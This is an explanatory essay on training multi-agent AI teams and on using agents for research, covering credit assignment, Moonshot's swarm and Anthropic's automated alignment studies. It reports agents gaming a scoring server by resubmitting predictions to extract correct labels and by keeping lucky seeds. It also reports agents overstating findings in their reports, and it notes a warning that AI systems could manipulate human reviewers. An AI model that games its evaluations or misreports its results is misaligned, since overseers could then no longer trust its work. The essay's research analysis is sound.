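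If a team of agents gets one reward, that reward doesn't show which agent earned it. An agent that contributed nothing to a success gets the same reward as the one that solved the problem, so it can learn to leave the work to others.

Each agent's environment also changes as the other agents learn. Suppose an orchestrator learns to ask for long reports because its subagents leave out important details. This helps at first, but once the subagents have learned to pick out what matters, the long reports only fill up the orchestrator's context window.

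An orchestrator can also stop delegating altogether, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". This is probably because an untrained orchestrator writes poor briefs, so it often gets better results by doing the work itself. Training then makes it delegate less, so it doesn't get enough practice to learn to delegate well.

### Who earned the reward?

One way to divide the credit is to ask how the team would have done without each agent. Agent i's credit is

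Dᵢ = R(team) − R(team without i)

where R is the team's result. Suppose three agents look for a faulty rain gauge, and the team finds it in 80% of attempts. The developers then run the task again with one agent missing.

| Agent's job | Success without this agent | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the engineers' notes | 30% | +50 points |
| Compares neighbouring stations | 60% | +20 points |
| Collects news reports about the weather | 90% | −10 points |

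Training with a shared reward would encourage all three agents equally, including the one whose news reports mislead the others. If each agent gets separate credit, training discourages the misleading agent's behaviour.

The method goes wrong when two agents do the same job. If the third agent also compared neighbouring stations, the team could lose either of the two without harm, so both would get zero credit even though the team needs one of them. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. But it requires a result for every possible combination of agents, which means 8 for three agents and 1,024 for ten.

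*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler method on pairs of small models solving mathematics problems. A "Thinker" wrote some reasoning, and a "Solver" read it and gave the answer. The Thinker's credit was the pair's result minus the result when the Solver worked alone. The Solver's credit needed a different formula, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score.

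On the main test, MATH500, all four models did better with separate credit than with a shared reward, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5, or five problems. With another training algorithm, one model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Separate credit also took more computation, because the Solver had to attempt the problems alone as well. So Li and colleagues don't claim that it is always better than a shared reward.

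*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes some alternatives. In LLM-MCA, a language model reads the whole team's history and judges what each agent contributed. In QLLM, a language model writes a program that calculates the credit. Both depend on the model recognising useful contributions, and experiments like Vaid's on cheating suggest that agents might learn to look useful to the judge.

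### Kimi's Agent Swarm

Moonshot avoided most of the credit problem by training only the orchestrator. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the subagents are earlier versions of the model, frozen so that they don't learn during training. The orchestrator treats a subagent's report like the output of any other tool. Only the orchestrator can earn the reward, and its surroundings stay much more stable. Moonshot began with small subagents to save computation and later switched to larger ones.

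The drawback is that the subagents never learn to write better reports or to question a bad brief.

Serial collapse was still possible, so the reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first part is a bonus for starting subagents, which gives the orchestrator a reason to practise delegation. On its own, this bonus would encourage reward hacking, because the orchestrator could start dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do. The second part therefore rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last part, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights of the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so that only the final result counted by the end of training.

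The training also limited how long a task could take. Moonshot measured this in "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent in each stage:

critical steps = Σₜ (mₜ + maxᵢ sₜ,ᵢ)

Here mₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and sₜ,ᵢ is the number that subagent i takes. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 38 steps, the stage counts as 39 critical steps. Dividing the same 60 steps evenly among the subagents would reduce the count to 21. Adding ten subagents with trivial jobs wouldn't lower the count, so the orchestrator saves time only by shortening the longest job.

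The practice tasks did not include instructions to use subagents. Many tasks, such as searching a large number of independent sources, were too big for one agent to finish within the limits, so dividing the work was the natural way to succeed.

### How much did the swarm gain?

The report compares K2.5 working alone with K2.5 directing a swarm. BrowseComp tests how well an agent finds obscure facts. WideSearch requires the agent to compile long lists of information, and the score reflects both how many items it finds and how many are right.

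| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's internal swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with the largest speedup at the highest scores. A single agent has to search for longer and longer to complete its list, whereas a swarm can send out more subagents.

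The swarm's gain of almost 18 points on BrowseComp comes partly from managing memory. When K2.5 worked alone but could discard its old history, it scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the published results don't include a swarm with an untrained orchestrator. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, but some of the gain would probably have come from having subagents at all, as it did in Anthropic's research system.

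An outside test suggests that the training did more to make K2.5 delegate readily than to make it delegate efficiently. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators. K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, saved at least as much time. *SwarmBench* attributes the difference to how well an orchestrator avoids waiting and repeated work. Training on critical steps should have discouraged both problems, but perhaps less so on tasks unlike the ones K2.5 had practised.

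### What became of the swarm?

Moonshot has since raised the swarm's limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps in K2.5 to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps in K2.6, released in April 2026. According to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm*, the feature now runs on the newer Kimi K3, and the method still trains only the orchestrator. The page gives BrowseComp scores of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for a swarm, which are very different from those in the technical report, but it doesn't describe the test conditions. It also advertises the swarm as about 4.5 times faster in general, although in the report this was the best result on one benchmark.

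Single agents have since overtaken the original swarm. In the July announcement of K3, Kimi (2026) reports a BrowseComp score of 91.2% with compaction. Without compaction, and with a context window of a million tokens, K3 scored 90.4%, which is 12 points more than K2.5 scored with a swarm. The announcement lists no swarm score for K3, and a swarm could add at most about nine points on this test.

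Moonshot's newer examples rely more on the volume of work. In one, 300 subagents compiled a table of the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. A single K3 could presumably do the same, but much more slowly. Users pay extra for the speed, because swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks.

### Training every member

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained all the agents in a team together. The team consists of copies of one small model, with no orchestrator and no fixed roles. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and decides for itself when to send a message and when to read the others' messages. If any agent finds the answer, the whole team receives

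R = 1 − 0.25u

where u is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. If none does, the reward is zero. A team that succeeds with half its tokens therefore gets 0.875, so agents have a small incentive not to chatter.

This reward is shared, so the credit problem applies. To address it, the researchers had eight teams attempt each problem and compared their rewards. Every agent in a team gets the same credit, based on how far its team's reward was above or below the average. A lazy member of a successful team still benefits that time, but if laziness is just as common in the teams that fail, the encouragement and discouragement cancel out over many problems.

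In the first task, each of four agents received a private number, and the team had to produce all four in ascending order. Teams trained with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for teams that learned by imitating successful attempts and 13% for teams whose agents were each rewarded only for their own answer.

The individually rewarded agents scored low because sending a number helps only the sender's teammates. These agents increasingly waited to read the others' numbers first, and many eventually sent nothing. With the shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on having each agent announce its number once to everyone.

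The number task is in one respect easier than Anthropic's hiring tests, because the agents know that every number matters. They don't have to recognise which of their private facts could change the result.

The teams had trained with four agents, but what they learned carried over to somewhat larger groups. With eight agents, they solved over 25 times as many problems as the best alternative. With sixteen, every method performed poorly. If each message has a 95% chance of getting through and ending up in the right place, an agent in a team of four collects all three missing numbers 86% of the time. In a team of sixteen, it collects all fifteen only 46% of the time.

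### Does training beat separate attempts?

In the second task, the agents searched a branching maze for an exit at one of 27 end points. Any agent could find the exit alone, so Jha and colleagues compared each team with the same number of separate agents. The separate agents had trained alone on a matched budget, and as a group they succeeded if any one of them found the exit. Many earlier studies of teams lacked such a comparison.

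With four agents, the team's advantage wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With six, it was significant, at about seven percentage points. In much larger groups, the separate agents nearly always found the exit too, so communication mainly let a smaller group do the same job.

The messages did help the agents divide the search. All the agents saw the doors in the same order, and those that couldn't communicate tended to start with the first door. These agents did much worse when the exit was behind the third door. Teams that could communicate succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was, because agents claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished.

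Individual rewards worked about as well as a shared one here, because a report from a teammate helps an agent find the exit for itself. A shared reward matters when an agent has to do something that benefits only the others.

Even in this experiment, training only partly replaced instructions. The prompt still explained the tools, suggested useful kinds of messages and, in the number task, gave an example of a message to everyone. In the maze, the agents also had to learn from demonstrations first. Without demonstrations, four-agent teams had no significant advantage over separate agents. The models were tiny by current standards, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each version only once, so another run might turn out differently.

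### Partners with goals of their own

Nobody has shown that these skills carry over to peers with different goals. K2.5 learned to direct subagents that follow its instructions, and the agents in *s³* were copies of one model with the same reward. Anthropic's newer Claude models were better than older ones at making peace when their instructions conflicted, though not necessarily because of their training.

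In the number task, the individually rewarded agents had the same model, tools and chance to communicate as the successful teams, but they learned to keep quiet once sharing was no longer rewarded. Learning to share everything could also be a problem, because an agent that makes a good teammate this way would be a poor negotiator for a customer who wants to keep their highest acceptable price secret. It would need to work out which agents are on its side, and training with a single shared reward gives it no practice at that.

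Developers will probably have to deal with agents that have different owners and competing interests before the research is ready. With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot introduced a preview of "Claw Groups", in which people can bring in their own agents from any device, running any model. Moonshot can train its orchestrator to work with these agents, but it can't train the agents themselves, and their owners may want different things. Epoch AI's forecast doesn't cover this case. Epoch AI considered the future much less certain once agents from different companies have competing interests.

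## How much research can agents do, alone and in teams?

Research includes deciding what question to ask, whereas a customer who orders a compiler can describe what it must do before anyone starts work. Someone studying whether heavy rain has become more common may discover halfway through that they can't answer the question from the records, and then has to find a better one.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposed tracking automation by listing the tasks that make up AI research, as a US government database does for ordinary jobs. Epoch AI's resulting scheme, which OpenAI uses to sort its agents' work, has six phases. The table applies them to the rainfall project.

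| Phase | Example | What could reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Ask whether heavy rain has become more common since 1960 | Perhaps nothing, until other researchers ignore the answer |
| Design | Choose the stations and a method of correcting their records | An expert's criticism, or a result that nobody can repeat |
| Build | Write the program that makes the corrections | Tests |
| Run | Process the records of 600 stations | Error messages and missing output |
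| Analyse | Work out whether a trend comes from the weather or from the new gauges of 1987 | A comparison with independent records |
| Communicate | Write up the result | Readers who misunderstand it |

Programs can check the building and running fairly well, but they help little with the decision at the start, where a mistake can waste all the later work.

### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents at Anthropic a research problem and left them to design, build, run and analyse experiments. The human researchers chose the question and the measure of success.

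The question comes from alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. People may one day have to train systems that know more than they do, so some of their corrections will be wrong. Wen and colleagues simulated this with two small language models. A weak "teacher" with half a billion parameters labelled examples, and a stronger "student" with four billion learned from those labels, some of which were wrong. In the main test, each example was a pair of chatbot answers, and the teacher had to label the one that people preferred.

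The measure is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that trains on the teacher's labels and reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

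Each agent had a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it could train models and test ideas in any order. It posted its findings to a shared forum and uploaded its code so the others could build on it. A separate server held the correct labels and returned only scores.

Some of the methods surprised the researchers. One of them, which reached 0.75, used the student's internal representation of the examples. If a label disagreed with the labels of similar examples, it was probably wrong, so the agent trained the student on the half of the data that looked most trustworthy. (The full method combined this with three other signals.)

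People with the same resources as the agents might have done much better than 0.23. The two researchers spent a week adapting existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also submit results as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues concede that this made the test set more like practice material.

### Different starting points

Because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team began with a different assigned research direction, while agents in the other chose their own. The team with assigned directions improved much faster and reached a higher final score.

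To see why, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents try nine kinds of method, H is about 3.2 bits. If seven try one kind and two try another, it is about 0.8. Without assigned directions, the entropy soon collapsed as agents crowded into a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions.

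The directions worked best when they were vague. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but these clustered around the same few approaches, and many that sounded principled didn't work. The agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than without one. An agent that set its own schedule would test a doubtful assumption with a small experiment first, whereas one following the fixed sequence went straight to full training.

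These lessons about workflow come from development runs, and the comparison of directions is based on one team of each kind. Still, people made an important contribution with very little effort by listing nine vague directions. That list is a small part of the "decide" phase, but the agents left to themselves didn't produce an equally varied one.

### Cheating and transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. For each of the five examples they were least sure about, they submitted their predictions with one possible label, then again with only that label changed. Whichever version scored higher had the correct label.

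In other cases, the agents trained with many random starting values, kept the result that happened to be best, and used it to train the next model. On some mathematics problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. On some programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten submissions for several hundred hours of work. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend using completely new data to test any method that agents discover.

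They did this with two of the methods. The best one also worked on the mathematics and programming problems. The other, which relied on the student's own untrained guesses, worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where those guesses were much weaker.

In the hardest test, at production scale, the researchers applied another of the agents' better methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get good enough preferences out of the base model, since they tried only one way of asking for them. Even so, a method that experts have to rework for each new setting is less finished than its score suggests.

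### Repairing ten faults

Two of the same researchers later worked on a broader test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that correct ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information.

For each fault, four agents first wrote a survey of the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, with a forum and a leaderboard. An agent started each round with an empty context window and a file of what it had already tried. It wrote a short paper describing its next method before seeing any results, so it couldn't change its reasons afterwards. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model.

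The scoring made it difficult to do well by improving only one measure. For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that covers 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the distance on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, so that a method could not succeed by making the model harmless but useless.

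For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person spent up to eight hours on an idea, which Chen's team carried out faithfully. The agents' best method outperformed the people's ideas on all seven faults for which people submitted them, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake them. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people.

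But the people had to submit a first idea without seeing any results, while the agents could repeatedly correct theirs. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores, and picking the best favours lucky ones. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only by random noise, the highest would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the methods' true level. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

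A monitor found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. Part of the improvement over the earlier project must come from the evaluator. These agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, so they had no labels to extract one at a time.

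Sharing work as a team plausibly helped the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one experiment on flattery, the agents covered 17.1% of the distance to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. Removing the literature survey lowered that figure slightly more, from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each result comes from a single run, so the benefit of sharing is uncertain.

Assigning directions no longer helped. Thirty runs that started from a person's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own, and giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either. A wider range of ideas was not associated with better results. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one approach from the literature. The newer model and the survey may explain why this result differs from Wen and colleagues'. Variety is also less valuable when the standard approach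 already works, as it apparently did for these well-studied faults.

In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This production-scale result is better than the earlier project's half-point gain, but Sonnet had optimised its data for that audit, while the released model's training had to cover much more than ten faults.

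### What is an agent-workday worth?

Usage inside a company shows what researchers find agents good for, without the need for a specially designed test. When OpenAI declared in September that it had its research intern, it also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, so a researcher who has four agents running for 6.2 hours each uses 3.1 agent-workdays.

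Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this figure as "more than three days of research output" per human day. But the figure measures how long agents run, so eight hours spent on a hopeless approach count as a full workday and a minute spent fixing a serious bug adds almost nothing.

OpenAI also found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI system judged the outcomes, and the success rates leave out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. If, for example, 30 tasks in 100 succeed, 30 fail and 40 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

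High-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced. Most of the growth was in code, technical help and monitoring experiments. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. But the share of text is a weak measure of who makes those decisions, because choosing the right experiment may take only a sentence, even if carrying it out takes ten thousand lines.

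More activity in the middle phases also doesn't speed up the whole project by the same amount. If building and running take 60% of a researcher's time and agents make both ten times as fast, Amdahl's law puts the whole project at 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. OpenAI similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. Its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

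The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises an update from November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that takes people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that takes four to eight hours. Researchers may have learned to choose more suitable tasks, so OpenAI can't attribute the whole increase to better models. Running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

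Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. The gap is surprisingly large for the two phases that are easiest to check, and it shows that a task with a clear test can still be hard.

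In interviews, OpenAI's staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training. If so, agents have begun to contribute to the design phase, though nobody outside the company can judge how much Codex contributed to those insights.

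None of these figures measures how much faster research becomes. For that, somebody has to compare people who differ only in the AI they use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the benefit of one model over another, not over working without AI, and the task had a single number to improve. (METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving almost twice as fast as before concerns a whole company and is not a randomised comparison.)

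### When there is no number to improve

Most research papers can't be reduced to a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on this kind of work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed its work as if for a leading conference.

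The usual alternative is to submit an AI-written paper to a conference and see whether the anonymous reviewers accept it. Kirgis and colleagues distrust that method because developers can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

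The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the ones the authors had taken, so the initial ideas weren't the main problem. But the agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as substantial findings.

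Both agents also gave up early. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both finished with time left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although neither paper met the agent's own standard.

The agents got good criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, as instructed, and no review recommended acceptance. The human authors later raised many of the same objections. But when the agents needed to design a new experiment to address an objection, they usually just added a caveat to the text. More reviewers would probably not have fixed these papers, because a review helps only if the agent receiving it can act on it.

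Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. To check whether the harness caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and nearly all the same failures appeared.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested agents' originality on a task that could be scored. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a method of training language models. They compared the gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper on that method.

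GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer models did better but didn't fully match the human method. They already had information about that method, so their results are weak evidence that models could invent it.

In Anthropic's two projects, agents did beat people on problems that also had a score. Much of the difference in results comes from the human work the agents had to beat. Wen and colleagues' agents competed with a week's tuning of older methods, and Chen and colleagues' agents competed with untested first ideas. Epoch AI's agents competed with a method that its inventors had developed, tested and thought worth publishing. Researchers also don't write papers about most of the ideas they try, so a published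 method is one of their successes. The average researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either, but the test didn't include that comparison.

Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own research. It gave six models 11 tasks in the October round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on criteria based on what Epoch AI expects of its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

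In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. An average of 82% means that the work met most of the criteria, not that 82% of it was ready to use. No model met Hong's full standard, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them decide when a project is done.

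### A laboratory in the loop

In the natural sciences, an experiment can act as the verifier. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, built a multi-agent system called Robin, which Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues described in 2025. Some of its agents search and summarise the scientific literature, another analyses data, and people carry out the laboratory work.

FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells that support the retina clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do this. Scientists tested the drugs on cells and returned the data. Robin analysed the data, proposed a further experiment to find which genes had become more active, and used the results to suggest more drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma, made the cells clear more waste.

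People chose the disease, but the system contributed to design and analysis, and it based its second round of suggestions on the results of the first. Kirgis and colleagues' agents rarely managed to change course like this. Working with laboratory results may have made it easier, because it is hard to interpret a result favorably when the drug does nothing to the cells.

Experiments on cells in a dish can confirm that ripasudil affects how cells clear waste, but only a trial in patients could establish that it protects their sight. Each round of experiments also takes far longer than a 30-minute run on a graphics processor, so agents can't try 150 methods and keep the best. They need to be much better at choosing which ones to try.

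### Is a verifier enough?

The agents did best where a program could score their work and worst where experts had to judge it. The main exception is Epoch AI's invention test, which shows that having a program score the work isn't enough for agents to do well. OpenAI's failures on inference code suggest the same.

Mathematics is a useful test of whether agents can do more than make small improvements to a score. Wen and colleagues' agents could see a PGR rise from 0.3 to 0.4 and continue in the same direction. A proof checker can confirm each finished step, but it can't show whether half a proof is on the right track. If agents could only make small improvements to a score, open problems in mathematics should be nearly out of reach.

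Models can find long, original arguments without a score to guide them at each step. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. In October the company released a collection of new results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. A clear standard of success probably helps earlier, during training, because developers can reward a model for solutions they know are correct. Rewarding a model for choosing a dataset that would convince an expert is much harder.

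The difficulty of checking results still limits how much anyone can rely on them. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day. A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, so the faulty argument had presumably not been fully formalized. Somebody still found the error within a day, because a reader can follow a proof line by line. The authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study thought that the agents had run the wrong experiments, a mistake that no single line of the paper contained.

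Outside mathematics, people usually have to build the verifier, and doing so may become the scarce skill. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Agents can't yet do this, judging by how poorly they designed evaluations in work by Kinniment and colleagues.

The mathematical results also leave the first phase of research almost untested, because a long-standing open problem already comes with an exact question that generations of mathematicians have wanted answered. The checker tests only whether a proof is correct, so it would also accept any number of new theorems that nobody has a reason to read.

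## What separates today's teams from an AI organisation?

An AI organisation is a group of agents that sets its own goals, keeps its knowledge when members change, settles conflicts, allocates resources and answers for its results. An orchestrated team can finish a huge project without doing all of this, because the people who start it do the rest. For example, people have so far made most of the decisions about which theorems are worth proving, which an AI organisation would make itself.

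| Function | In a team today | In an AI organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | A person orders a browser, a compiler or a proof | Agents choose projects and drop those that no longer make sense |
| Keeping knowledge | Files and Git histories cover one project | Lessons carry over to other projects and newer models |
| Settling conflicts | A third agent merges clashing code, and people usually resolve clashing instructions | Agents reach decisions that the losing side accepts |
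| Allocating resources | A person sets the budget for each run | Agents decide which project gets more computing power |
| Answering for results | The company that runs the agents | The organisation makes good its errors and corrects their cause |

The gap is probably narrowest for knowledge, since Anthropic's "dreaming" process already collects lessons from many sessions. It is widest for responsibility, because an agent has no money to repay a customer and no job to lose. A customer who wants compensation has to go to the company behind the agent.

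An organisation can also reach conclusions that most of its members reject. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of agents to corporations, which can have beliefs and goals of their own. Suppose three agents should publish a rainfall dataset only if its corrections are right and its records are complete. One agent believes both, another only that the corrections are right, and the third only that the records are complete. Two of the three accept each condition, so a group that votes on each condition separately will publish, although only one member thinks it should.

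Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal this. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on institutions for economies of agents, identifies the same gap between verifying single agents and showing that a whole system is safe.

### What agents gain from being software

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* that AI firms would grow, coordinate and improve at unprecedented speed. He thinks people who imagine a clever assistant for everyone overlook the collective advantages AIs have because they are digital. A company can copy an AI, distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it) or merge what several copies have learned. Human firms can't do this with their staff, so hiring and training limit them.

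Suppose one engineer at a company knows every quirk of its 600 weather stations, and each expert can train two newcomers a year. The company will have three experts after one year and 243 after five. If the expert is an agent, the company can copy the model and its notes 242 times in an afternoon. Each copy can also work 168 hours a week, compared with the engineer's 40.

Tomašev and colleagues add that one coordinating agent could deal with every member directly. In a human company where each manager supervises ten people, a thousand workers need 111 managers in three layers. Anthropic's November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had one lead agent and 999 helpers. But if each helper sent the lead a 2,000-token report, the total would be about two million tokens, too many for a one-million-token context window. The helpers exchanged much of their work through a database.

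An agent and its copy have exactly the same knowledge only at the moment of copying. After that, each learns different things, and Anthropic points out that passing context to another agent takes about as much work as acting on it. Patel also assumes agents that can already do basically anything a person can. He argues for what such agents could achieve together, but gives little guidance on how soon they will exist.

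### Limits to copying

Adding copies of an agent increases how much work gets done much more than it improves judgement, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred copies can process a hundred times as many rainfall records as one, but asking all of them whether the project is a good idea adds little to asking one.

Similarity can also make a whole group of agents fail at once, because they can all make the same bad decision. Anthropic had agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone does well by cooperating but each player can gain by betraying the others. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which ruined their rewards. An organisation of copies might make the same risky choice in every department. Similarity also weakens Patel's expectation that successful AI firms will spread through selection,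 because selection requires differences between firms.

Some work must also happen in order, as Amdahl's law allows for, and some has to wait for equipment. In AI research, the scarce equipment is computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

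L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, from people or agents, and C is the computing power available for experiments. With C fixed, ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives 12.6 times. These figures overstate the gain from copying agents, because ten agents have to coordinate and so increase L less than tenfold.

Human review is also hard to scale. If a thousand agents each finish one piece of work an hour, day and night, they produce 24,000 pieces a day. A person who spends 15 minutes on each piece can review 32 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 750 reviewers to check everything. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system could overwhelm human reviewers or manipulate them.

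Eight reviewers could check one in every hundred pieces of work, but a single disastrous error would then have a 99% chance of getting through. The company could use agents as reviewers instead, but copies of the model that did the work are likely to miss the same mistakes.

### No reputation to lose

Human organisations also have gullible members and conflicting interests. Drawing on its experiments on lying scouts and private facts, Anthropic argues that they cope better than teams of agents because societies don't rely on every person being a good judge. A seller who lies loses customers, a court discounts testimony from people with something to gain but protects a lone witness, and peer review sets an author's claims against a critic's. These institutions change what people gain by misleading others and catch misplaced trust.

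Anthropic argues that agents don't yet have equivalents of these institutions. An agent has no reputation to protect, can't take a dispute to court and works with others who won't remember how it behaved last time. Every model Anthropic tested understood in the abstract that sources have motives and that a consensus can be wrong, but they didn't reliably act on this without prompting.

The human versions would be hard to transfer because they depend on facts about people. A dishonest trader can't easily become someone else, but an agent with a bad record can restart under a new name. If someone copies the agent a hundred times, it's unclear whether every copy should inherit the record. Anthropic therefore wants new systems designed for members that can replicate and improve themselves, as well as environments that put agents under the kind of social pressure that shaped people.

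### General ability spread across many agents

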